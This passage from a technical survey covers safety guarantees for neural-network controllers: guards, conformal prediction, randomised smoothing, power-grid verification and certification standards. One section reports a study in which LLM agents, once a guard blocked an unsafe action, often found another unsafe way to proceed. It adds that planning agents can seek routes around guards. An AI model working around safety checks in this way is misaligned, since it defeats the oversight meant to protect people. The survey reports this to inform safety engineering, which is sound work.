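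Electricity grids are a particularly difficult case. Supply has to match demand at every moment, so a grid can't be stopped the way a train can. Disconnecting an overloaded line pushes its power onto other lines, which may then overload too. Cutting off customers can protect the equipment, but it may also cut off a hospital. The fallback therefore has to be a conventional controller that can run the grid for as long as necessary. Operators often have one, since they ran their grids before neural networks were available, but they would have to keep it ready and show that it can take over from any state the neural network might leave the grid in.

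### When the guard intervenes too often

A guard can keep a system safe and still make it useless. If the network is set to hold the tank level at 7.6 metres and the guard closes the valve at 7.5, the guard will repeatedly override it. The tank won't overflow, but the valve will wear out and the network will hardly ever be in control.

Measurements of this problem come mainly from software agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents that use language models to plan and carry out tasks. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guard blocked one unsafe action, the agents often found another unsafe way to proceed.

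That result rests on a single study, and unlike a valve controller, a planning agent can look for ways around a guard. Dantas and colleagues also point out that the guarantees of current runtime monitors for agents cover only single steps or short periods. The tank's guard avoids this weakness because its switching condition accounts for what the fallback can do afterwards. A guard that only checked whether the current level was below 8 metres would step in too late.

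Engineers can reduce the number of interventions by training the network with the guard in place, or by replacing a forbidden command with the nearest allowed one instead of handing over to the fallback. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a related technique, "shield layers", which are built into the network and give zero probability to any output that could violate a stated constraint. Either way, a proof of safety doesn't show how often a guard intervenes in normal operation, so engineers should measure this before deployment.

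### Proving the software around the network

Guards, fallbacks and most of the other software around a network are conventional programs. Proving such programs correct used to be too expensive for almost everyone, but AI is changing this quickly. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't rely on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

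Galois' *High Voltage* describes an attempt to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up encrypted connections using the WireGuard protocol. The project aims to prove, with AI assistance and much faster than by hand, that the deployed code follows the protocol and handles memory safely. Work like this matters to a grid or water company because an attacker who can alter sensor readings or commands can defeat a guard without tampering with the neural network.

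Some sceptics about formal guarantees for AI support this work too. *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but argues that this is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Verified software still depends on a specification that fits the world, as *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* points out. For the tank, a theorem prover could confirm that the guard starts closing the valve when the reading exceeds 7.5 metres. But if rust has slowed the valve so that it takes 20 minutes to close instead of 12, the level could still reach 8.2 metres and the tank would overflow, even though every line of the guard's code had been proved correct.

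## What probabilistic guarantees offer instead

Engineers often cannot prove that a large network, or one that relies on a camera, behaves correctly on every input, but they may still be able to show that failures are rare. The meaning of such a probabilistic guarantee depends on what is random, which could be the input, the calibration data, or noise that the engineer adds on purpose.

### Statistical testing

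The simplest method is to draw inputs at random from the conditions the network will meet in operation, run the network on them and count the failures. Suppose each input causes a failure with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If engineers see no failures, they can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest value left is

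p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about one in a thousand.

The value of p is a fixed property of the network and its conditions of use, so only the choice of test inputs is random. If engineers repeated the test many times with fresh inputs, their bound would fall below p at most 5 per cent of the time.

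The method works for a network of any size, because it only requires running the network and checking its outputs. But the trials have to be independent. A camera that takes 20 frames a second records 72,000 in an hour, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the hour of footage counts as far fewer than 72,000 trials.

### Conformal prediction

In statistical testing, engineers define a failure and then measure how often it happens. In conformal prediction, they choose a tolerated miss rate ε and calculate how wide an error margin has to be to achieve it. They collect m calibration examples that played no part in training and give each a score, such as the error in a distance estimate. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one at position

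ℓ = (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up,

as the margin. For a new example,

Pr(new score ≤ score at position ℓ) ≥ 1 − ε.

With 19 examples and a miss rate of 5 per cent, ℓ is 19, so the margin is the largest of the 19 errors. Each of the 20 examples, including the new one, is equally likely to have the largest error. The new error therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of exceeding the margin.

This argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition.

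The formula averages over the calibration examples as well as the new one, but an engineer has only one calibration set, which may be an unlucky one. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore use a guarantee with two levels: a coverage, which is the share of new cases within the margin, and a confidence that the calibration set achieves that coverage. If the margin is the largest of the m scores, the confidence in a coverage of at least 1 − ε is

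1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ.

This is the same calculation as for statistical testing, so a confidence of 95 per cent again takes about 3/ε examples.

To check a property of a network, researchers sample inputs that satisfy the property's precondition and calibrate a region that should contain the outputs. If the region includes no unsafe output, the property holds for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, weighted by the sampling distribution, whereas an ordinary proof would cover all of them.

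### Results on larger networks

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, offers conformal prediction for networks too large for its sound methods. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tried it on three randomly chosen properties of TinyYOLO, an object detector from the verification competition. The tool trains a simpler model to imitate the detector, then calibrates a margin for the difference between the two. With 9,230 calibration samples per property, it found that all three properties held, at 99.9 per cent coverage and 99.9 per cent confidence, taking about two minutes for each.

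Ladner and colleagues list this option among NNV's methods in the 2026 competition. The competition has no separate category for probabilistic answers, so some of NNV's "proved" verdicts may be only probabilistic.

Hashemi and colleagues analyzed networks that label every pixel in an image, for example as road or pavement. One network has 8.3 million output numbers, and giving each its own margin would produce a very loose region. The researchers instead approximated each output by a mixture of outputs they had already sampled, and calibrated margins only for the remaining error.

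| Images | Parameters | Calibration samples | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 14.8 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 minutes |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 921 | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

The Cityscapes experiment used the simpler method with separate margins. The running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an image, so the method scales well. But 99.9 per cent is a low standard for a controller. If a network made ten decisions a second and missed one in a thousand, it would fail every 100 seconds on average.

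### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Hashemi and colleagues trace to work on classifiers in 2019, protects against the worst small change to an input. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and one class wins with a probability p above one half. Then no change smaller than

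R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most likely answer. R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. The formula works because a small change to the input only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the winning class stays ahead.

Engineers estimate p by sampling. They use a few noisy copies to pick the likely winner, then test it on fresh ones, for example 1,000. If all 1,000 agree, p is at least 0.997 with 95 per cent confidence. With σ = 0.25 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, R is then 0.69. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image, each number changes by about three steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

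The noise is the only random element, so the guarantee also covers a change an attacker has carefully chosen. Very high confidence is also easy to reach, because engineers can generate as much noise as they like. If they accept only a one-in-a-billion chance that the certificate is wrong, rather than one in 20, the same 1,000 copies still give an R of 0.51.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system must run the network many times for each decision. The certificate also has the weaknesses of any local robustness guarantee.

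### When future inputs differ from the samples

Statistical testing and conformal prediction both assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the samples. Li and colleagues point out that engineers can test this assumption and that conformal guarantees cannot be trusted if it fails.

An attacker violates the assumption by choosing inputs instead of drawing them at random. In the networks with planted counterexamples described earlier, even a determined search failed to find the dangerous inputs. Random sampling would almost certainly miss them too, but the person who planted them could still use them.

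A rare storm can cause harm without violating the assumption. Suppose storms occur in 0.1 per cent of operating hours, and a network fails in every storm but never otherwise. The network meets a guarantee of 99.9 per cent, though all its failures come when the power grid is under the most strain. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen hours would have a 37 per cent chance of including no storm. If storms later become five times as common, the failure rate rises fivefold and the guarantee no longer holds.

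Operators also change the grid. A new power line or solar farm alters flows throughout the network, so samples from before the change no longer represent the conditions the controller will operate in. Engineers then have to collect new samples before they can claim a valid bound.

### The arithmetic of very low failure rates

For critical aircraft systems, a common target is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The rule of 3/n shows how much testing such targets require:

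| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Conformal prediction needs just as much data. Position ℓ must fall within the list of scores, so m must be at least 1/ε − 1. With one example per hour and a miss rate of one in a billion, the averaged guarantee requires 999,999,999 examples, and 95 per cent confidence in a particular calibration set requires about 3 billion.

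Researchers made this argument about conventional software long before neural networks became common. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also considered extrapolating from how software improves as programmers fix bugs. For six test programs, finding just the last bug that programmers had to remove would have taken 45,000 to 680,000 years.

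Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure will survive another t hours with probability

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours but only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving another billion. The system may be that reliable, but the test provides almost no evidence that it is.

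### Ways to reduce the testing

Operating hours can be pooled across many units. A million cars each driven for an hour a day would accumulate 3 billion hours in just over eight years, while a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years. These hours come only after deployment, so the public bears the risk. Units with the same network may also fail together in the same storm, and retraining the network restarts the count. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about bug fixes, because a bad fix can make software less reliable by any amount.

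If a computer can simulate an hour of the water tank in a millisecond, one processor can cover 3 billion hours in 35 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. The main doubts are then about the test setup and the program that decides whether each result is correct. For example, if the simulation leaves out a rusty valve in the tank, running it for longer won't reveal the valve.

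A proof or a careful design process can give engineers reason to believe, before testing, that a system has no dangerous faults. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure of this, assume the worst about the other 10 per cent, and then run the system for t hours without a failure. The worst case is a fault that occurs about once in t hours, because frequent faults would have shown up in testing and extremely rare ones add little risk. The expected failure rate is then at most about 0.04/t, so reaching one failure per billion hours takes about 40 million failure-free hours. If the engineers are 99 per cent sure, it takes under 4 million, which a thousand units could complete in five months.

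*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian reasoning of this kind to neural networks, with formal verification as one source of prior evidence. The 99 per cent is hard to justify. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents are sufficiently improbable. A proof of local robustness is also weak evidence that a network has no dangerous faults, because local robustness doesn't cover many of the ways a network can fail.

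Suppose a redundant system takes a majority vote among three separately written programs, each of which is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, the system would fail roughly once per 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, it could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

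Experiments suggest that different versions of a program do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different programs tend to fail on the same ones. Networks trained on similar photographs would probably also share difficulties, for example with fog.

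It is better to pair a network with a guard simple enough to be faultless. If the network fails once in 100,000 hours and the guard has a 1 per cent chance of containing any fault, the expected rate of joint failure is at most one in 10 million hours. This requires the two estimates to be independent, but the same inputs can be difficult for both the network and the guard.

### Combining proofs with statistics

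A verifier that can't settle a property everywhere can often settle it for most inputs, as in the braking study with colour images. Engineers can then test the rest. If a proof covers a set A of inputs,

Pr(failure) = Pr(input outside A) × Pr(failure, given an input outside A).

If only one input in a thousand falls outside A, a failure rate of one in a million on those inputs is enough for an overall rate of one in a billion. Showing this takes 3 million failure-free trials on inputs outside A instead of 3 billion on all inputs. But this saves time only if engineers can generate inputs outside A on demand and in realistic proportions, because waiting for 3 million of them to occur in normal operation would take 3 billion inputs. The engineers also need evidence that no more than one input in a thousand falls outside A.

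Statistical methods can also justify one of a proof's assumptions. Geng and colleagues treat the output of a perception network as the true quantity plus an error. They bound the error with conformal prediction and then use the known equations of motion to compute reachable sets, so they don't need a model of every image the camera might take. In the water tank example, suppose a camera reads the gauge and there is a 99 per cent probability that its largest error in a day is below 5 centimetres. The proof that the guard prevents an overflow then applies to a new day with at least that probability.

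Errors at successive moments are related, which makes calibration harder. One solution is to divide the tolerated miss rate among the time steps. For a rate of 5 per cent over 200 steps, each step may miss only 0.025 per cent of the time. Meeting that limit takes at least 3,999 calibration runs and produces wide margins. Using the largest error in each run as a single score needs only 19 runs, but the margin is as wide in easy conditions as in hard ones.

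Geng and colleagues instead calculate separate margins for different regions of the state space because, for example, a camera image may blur at high speed. They tested this on a simulated car that uses images to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with laser sensors. In both tests, the reachable sets were much smaller than those from an earlier method that adjusts the margins over time. The guarantee still assumes that new runs start from the same distribution of states as the calibration runs and have the same kind of sensor errors.

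Proofs can also serve as the trials in a statistical test. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates how often a property holds by drawing weights at random and running a conventional verifier on each resulting network. Each trial covers every input in a given set, including any that an attacker might choose, because only the weights are random. If 300 networks in a row passed, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the property holds for at least 99 per cent of the networks in the distribution.

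## A worked case from the power grid

Optimal power flow involves all six premises. It is also a favourable case for verification because its safety limits are numbers and its physics follows known equations.

### Optimal power flow

Grid operators decide how much each power station produces. Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest way to meet demand within the grid's limits. Each generator has a minimum and a maximum output, each line can carry only so much power, and the voltage must stay within a set range at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect.

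The full alternating current (AC) problem is nonlinear and hard to solve for large grids. Wind and solar power make supply less predictable, so operators need to solve it for many scenarios and closer to real time. A neural network can learn to predict a nearly optimal solution directly from the demand at each bus. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained networks that were 40 to 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver, with solutions within about 4 per cent of the optimal cost.

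A conventional solver enforces the limits, but a network only imitates past solutions and may break them. The worst-case violation is the largest amount by which the network's answer breaks a limit, over every combination of loads in a given range. For a generator with limits p_min and p_max, it is the maximum over all allowed loads of

max(p − p_max, p_min − p, 0),

where p is the output that the network chooses. A worst-case violation of zero means that the network always respects the limit.

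### A grid with two generators

Suppose a city needs d megawatts, where d is between 60 and 100. A remote power station can supply it for 20 euros per megawatt-hour over a line that carries at most 80 megawatts. A station in the city charges 50 euros per megawatt-hour. The cheapest plan is to use the remote station for the first 80 megawatts and the city station for the rest.

A network has learned this rule imperfectly. It sets the city station's output to

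c = 0.8 · ReLU(d − 80),

and the remote station supplies the remaining d − c over the line. To find the worst overload v, an engineer can write the network as a mixed-integer program with one on-off switch a, using the encoding described earlier:

maximise v = d − 0.8h − 80, subject to

For an input d with 60 ≤ d ≤ 100, the ReLU output h = max(0, d − 80) can be encoded exactly with a binary variable a (0 or 1) and four linear constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ d − 80, h ≤ 20a, and h ≤ d − 80 + 20(1 − a). The constraints force h = 0 when a = 0 and h = d − 80 when a = 1.

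If a is 0, then h is 0 and d can't exceed 80, so the line is not overloaded. If a is 1, then h equals d − 80 and the overload is 0.2(d − 80), which is largest when d is 100. The worst-case violation is therefore 4 megawatts. At that point the city station produces 16 megawatts instead of 20, and the line carries 84.

Testing only demands up to 95 would have found an overload of at most 3 megawatts. Checking cost alone would also have misled. At full demand, the network's plan costs 2,480 euros an hour and the correct one costs 2,600, so the network appears to save money by overloading the line.

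The same method works for larger grids if engineers use the direct-current (DC) model, a standard simplification that assumes constant voltage magnitudes. Power then divides among the lines in fixed proportions, so every line flow is a linear function of generation and demand. Most of the binary (on-off) variables in the program come from the ReLUs.

### The first guarantees

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to compute such guarantees for networks that solve the DC problem. They used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses and trained five networks for each, all with three hidden layers of 50 units. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum. They compared the worst violation among 100,000 sampled load patterns with the worst that the mixed-integer program found:

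| Buses | Maximum total load | Generator limits: samples | Generator limits: worst case | Line limits: samples | Line limits: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 MW | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 57 | 1,251 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | 4,242 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 | 23,526 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was 33 times larger than any in the samples. The generator violation was 998 megawatts, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. Yet the networks' average error on this grid was only 0.3 per cent of the generators' operating ranges. On the 57-bus grid, the program showed that no load pattern in the range would overload a line.

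About half of the worst generator violations occurred at the slack generator, which makes up the difference between demand and the output of all the other generators. It therefore absorbs every error the neural network makes elsewhere. In the example above, the remote station is the slack generator.

The worst cases were at the edges of the load range, as in the example. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range by 8 percentage points at each end, the worst-case violations on the three grids they examined fell to less than a fifth of their original size. An engineer can therefore train a network on a wider range of loads than it will handle in use, but the network needs some other protection if demand leaves the narrower range.

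Computing the guarantees took about five minutes per network on a laptop. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) later adapted α,β-CROWN to the task by adding ReLU layers that compute the largest of many violations, so one run covers all the lines. The conference version, *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, reports that the method can be more than 100 times faster than a general-purpose optimiser. The test problems were security-constrained, meaning the grid must also stay within its limits after a component fails.

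### Alternating current

The DC model ignores voltage limits and reactive power, the power that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle. In the AC model, line flows depend on products of voltages, so the verification problem is nonlinear even without the network's ReLUs. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) cites an earlier attempt on a grid of only 39 buses, in which the optimiser could not determine the worst line overload within five hours. The paper's method replaces both the physics and the ReLUs with a convex relaxation, a simpler problem whose answer is an upper limit on the true worst case.

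Giraud and colleagues verified AC networks for grids of 57 to 793 buses, with every load again between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal value. They compared two designs. A "power network" sets the generators' outputs and voltages, and a conventional program then calculates the state of the rest of the grid. The program uses repeated approximation, which the verifier can't analyse, so the researchers could not verify the line flows. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, from which fixed formulas give all the other quantities.

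To make the networks easier to verify, the researchers added a penalty during training for the worst violation that CROWN's bounds allowed. CROWN needs simple functions, so they replaced the difficult parts of the physics. A voltage's magnitude, for example, is √(x² + y²), where x and y are its two components. They used

larger component + 0.414 × smaller component,

which never underestimates the magnitude and overestimates it by at most about 8 per cent. For components of 3 and 4, it gives 5.24 instead of 5.

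After training, they applied the full α,β-CROWN to the actual equations. They asked it to prove that the violation never exceeds some threshold, lowered the threshold after each success and raised it after each failure or timeout. The result is the lowest threshold the verifier managed to prove in the time available, and the true worst case may be much smaller. For the voltage networks, the thresholds for bus voltages were as follows, in units of the nominal voltage:

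| Buses | Ordinary training: tests | Ordinary training: proved limit | Worst-case training: tests | Worst-case training: proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The "tests" columns give the largest violation on 5,000 sampled load patterns. Worst-case training also reduced the proved limits on line overloads at least sevenfold, and to zero on the 57-bus grid. This training increased the training time for the largest voltage network from 20 to 28 hours.

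Giraud and colleagues conclude that their method cuts worst-case violations by one to two orders of magnitude, but their table supports a weaker claim. On the 793-bus grid, the true worst-case violation lies between 0.01 and 53 times the nominal voltage for the ordinary network, and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the network trained with their method. These ranges overlap, so either network could have the smaller worst case. The upper limit of 53 mostly reflects loose bounds. The training clearly made the networks easier to verify, but it may have reduced the true worst-case violations by much less than the paper claims.

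The researchers acknowledge that even 0.35 may be too high for widespread use. Grids usually keep voltages within about 10 per cent of their nominal value, so this bound would allow a voltage far outside the normal range.

### The ml4acopf benchmark

VNN-COMP has its own AC benchmark, ml4acopf, which researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory proposed. It has 69 problems and nine networks, with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs. Kaulen and colleagues list the four kinds of property it covers:

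- **Power balance:** the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it.
- **Thermal limits:** no line carries more than it can bear.
- **Generation limits:** each generator's active and reactive output stays within its range.
- **Voltage limits:** the voltage magnitude at each bus stays within its range.

Each property allows a small violation, and the verifier has to prove that the network never exceeds it.

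The AC equations in this benchmark contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB can't express, so the benchmark builds the equations into the network file. The first part of each file is the network that predicts the solution, and the second part calculates how far that solution violates each limit. The VNN-LIB property then only has to set an upper bound on the final number. This avoids the notation problem but makes the network harder to verify, because it now contains sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids as well as ReLUs.

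Four tools produced results on the benchmark in 2025 and nine in 2026, according to Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues:

| Tool | Proofs 2025 | Counterexamples 2025 | Proofs 2026 | Counterexamples 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 | 5 | 62 | 6 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 60 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 45 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 36 | 3 | 34 | 6 |
| NNV | 17 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 17 | 0 |
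| n2v, a Python successor to NNV | – | – | 13 | 3 |
| SobolBox | 54 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Agate | – | – | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox's 54 "proofs" from 2025 are only sampling results, as explained earlier. The organisers marked 15 of Agate's answers wrong in 2026, but they marked none of the other tools' answers wrong in either year.

The proposers chose the load ranges and thresholds so that a simple gradient search would not easily find a violation. The verifiers still found violations, which is a good reason to use them even when a full proof is out of reach. But each problem covers only small changes around one load pattern with a known solution. Giraud and colleagues considered a much larger set of loads, which helps explain why their limits are much looser.

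### Networks that judge grid security

Operators also need to know whether the grid would survive a fault. Before co-writing the 2020 paper on optimal power flow, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis verified classifiers that label an operating state as secure or insecure. They guaranteed local robustness, which doesn't show that the labels are correct.

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) describes a network for contingency analysis, which predicts the state of the grid after a component such as a line fails. For each contingency, the method uses convex optimisation to limit how sharply the network can respond to changes in its input. It uses these limits to certify that the network meets certain mathematical conditions.

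### The six premises

1. **The problem can be solved in feasible time: partly met.** For the DC model, exact answers take minutes on grids of up to 300 buses. For the AC model, α,β-CROWN solves nearly all the benchmark problems, but over a wide range of loads it can prove only loose limits. National grids can have thousands of buses. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) addresses exact verification at larger scales.

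2. **The verdict is correct: partly met.** Nobody has produced independently checkable certificates for these results. Venzke and colleagues also took a shortcut that weakens their guarantees. If a ReLU was always on or always off in the sampled data, they fixed it in that state, which applied to 57 per cent of the units. Another load pattern might switch one of these units, so the true worst case could be higher than the one they computed.

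3. **The verified network is the one that runs: partly met.** None of these studies proves anything about the program with its rounding errors. But rounding matters less here than for a classifier, where a tiny error can change the answer completely. A tiny error in a generator's output changes the violation by a tiny amount, and engineers can add a margin for it. They need a larger margin for voltage networks, because some short lines magnify errors. Giraud and colleagues give an example in which a voltage error of 0.01 units becomes a current error of about 50 units. On such a line, a rounding error of 0.0000001 would become 0.0005.

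4. **The wanted property can be stated: met.** Every limit is a number, and every quantity has a formula. Building the AC equations into the network file is awkward, and a mistake there would change the property, but engineers can check those equations against a conventional power-flow program.

5. **The stated property amounts to safe behaviour: partly met.** The limits are the right ones, but the proofs leave out some important conditions. They assume that every line is in service, so a single outage can invalidate them. They also exclude loads above 100 per cent of the nominal level, where the grid is under the most strain. The voltage networks have a further weakness, because the voltages they predict may not deliver the power that customers need. On the 793-bus grid, the network with worst-case training missed individual loads by an average of 15 per cent for active power and 28 per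 cent for reactive power. Giraud and colleagues measured these errors on test data but didn't include them in the verified limits. A network could therefore satisfy every verified limit while solving the problem for the wrong demand.

6. **The component's safety carries over to the whole system: unmet.** Each proof covers one calculation, but an operator needs a sequence of them. Suppose the network sets a power station to 20 megawatts and, five minutes later, to 80. Both outputs may be within the limits, but if the station can add only 5 megawatts a minute, it will be 35 megawatts short. Giraud and colleagues leave such ramping limits to future work. The proofs also don't cover what happens in the seconds after a fault, or how the network interacts with protective equipment and human operators.

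Some of the remaining violations are easy to prevent. Giraud and colleagues point out that operators can clamp a generator's output to its permitted range. But if a clamped generator produces less than planned, another has to produce more, which changes the flows on the lines. The proof about those flows then no longer applies, because it concerned the original plan.

A runtime guard is more promising, because checking a plan is much easier than finding the best one. Before using the neural network's answer, the operator can run an ordinary power-flow calculation to check whether the answer breaks any limit, and switch to the conventional solver if it does. The neural networks used for power grids already require this calculation to determine the state of the grid, and even with it included, they are 40 to 140 times faster than solving the whole problem with the conventional solver.

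Verification is still useful alongside such a guard because it can show in advance whether failures occur mostly at high demand, when operators have the least time to wait for the conventional solver.

None of these studies describes an operator relying on such a proof in live operation. Venzke et al. and Giraud et al. used public test grids and simulated loads. *E-Globe* (2026), which presents a new verifier, describes neural network deployment as slow in safety-critical areas such as power grids.

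## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

Certification is an authority's decision that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The applicant has to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that accidents are impossible. The authority can attach operating limits, such as a maximum wind speed or a rule that a human must confirm each action.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide such a case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. They treat formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside others such as test results, expert judgement and data from operation. The water tank from earlier sections shows where a proof fits. If a neural network controls the valve, part of the safety case might look like this:

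| Claim | Typical evidence | What a formal proof can add |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found all the important hazards | expert reviews, accident records | nothing |
| The network closes the valve whenever the reading exceeds 7.5 metres | tests | certainty for every reading in the range |
| Closing the valve at 7.5 metres prevents an overflow | calculations, simulations | certainty within a model of the tank |
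| The installed program matches the verified network | conversion checks, tests on the controller | a bound on rounding errors |
| The valve closes within 12 minutes | measurements, maintenance records | nothing |
| The gauge rarely fails | failure data, a second gauge | nothing |

A flawless proof that the network is correct may reduce the total risk only slightly. If engineers expect ten overflows per million hours, nine from a stuck gauge and one from a network error, the proof prevents one of the ten.

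Lee and colleagues argue that this kind of case is harder to make for modern AI because developers discover a model's abilities only after training, and because suppliers may update a model without the system owner's control. Both problems are less serious for a small controller with fixed weights.

### The rules in December 2026

| Document | Scope | Status | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | aircraft software | current since 2011 | allowed in place of some tests |
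| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | machine learning in aviation | guidance since 2024 | a possible form of evidence |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | machine learning in aviation | draft | open until publication |
| IEC 61508 | industrial safety systems | second edition, 2010 | recommended from the second of four levels |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functional safety | technical report, 2024 | not required |
| EN 50716, successor to EN 50128 | railway software | published 2023 | recommended, most strongly at the top two levels |
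| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | robustness of neural networks | published 2023, voluntary | the subject of the standard |
| EU AI Act | high-risk AI, including some infrastructure | duties postponed to December 2027 | not required |

None of these documents makes a formal proof about a neural network compulsory.

### Aviation

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C as a way of showing that aircraft software complies with their regulations. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. For the more critical levels, engineers have to trace the code back to requirements, test it against them and measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

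Requirements tracing and test coverage don't suit neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. Coverage isn't informative either, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can achieve 100 per cent.

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The method must be sound, and engineers must justify every assumption behind it. A proof that assumes a neural network computes with exact real numbers would not be enough until they had accounted for rounding. If they analyse the source code instead of the compiled program, they must also show that the property still holds after compilation. Engineers must still run some tests on the real hardware.

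The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has added guidance for machine learning, centred on "learning assurance", which extends the usual checks on software development to training data and trained models. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary of the early European and American guidance, applicants need requirements-based verification against a formal specification, evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operating domain, and a numerical limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data. A proof can contribute to the first two, but the third needs statistical evidence because it depends on how likely different inputs are.

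EASA also expects engineers to document every step that converts the trained network into the installed one, and to show that these steps do not degrade its behaviour. If the hardware or software platform changes, they must work out which evidence to renew. These objectives directly address the implementation gap, though test results may satisfy them.

For now, EASA accepts only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and none at levels A or B, the two most critical. Even a perfect proof would not make a network eligible for those levels under the current limits. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will revisit these limits as assurance methods improve. It is exploring formal methods as acceptable evidence, along with runtime monitors and automatic test generation.

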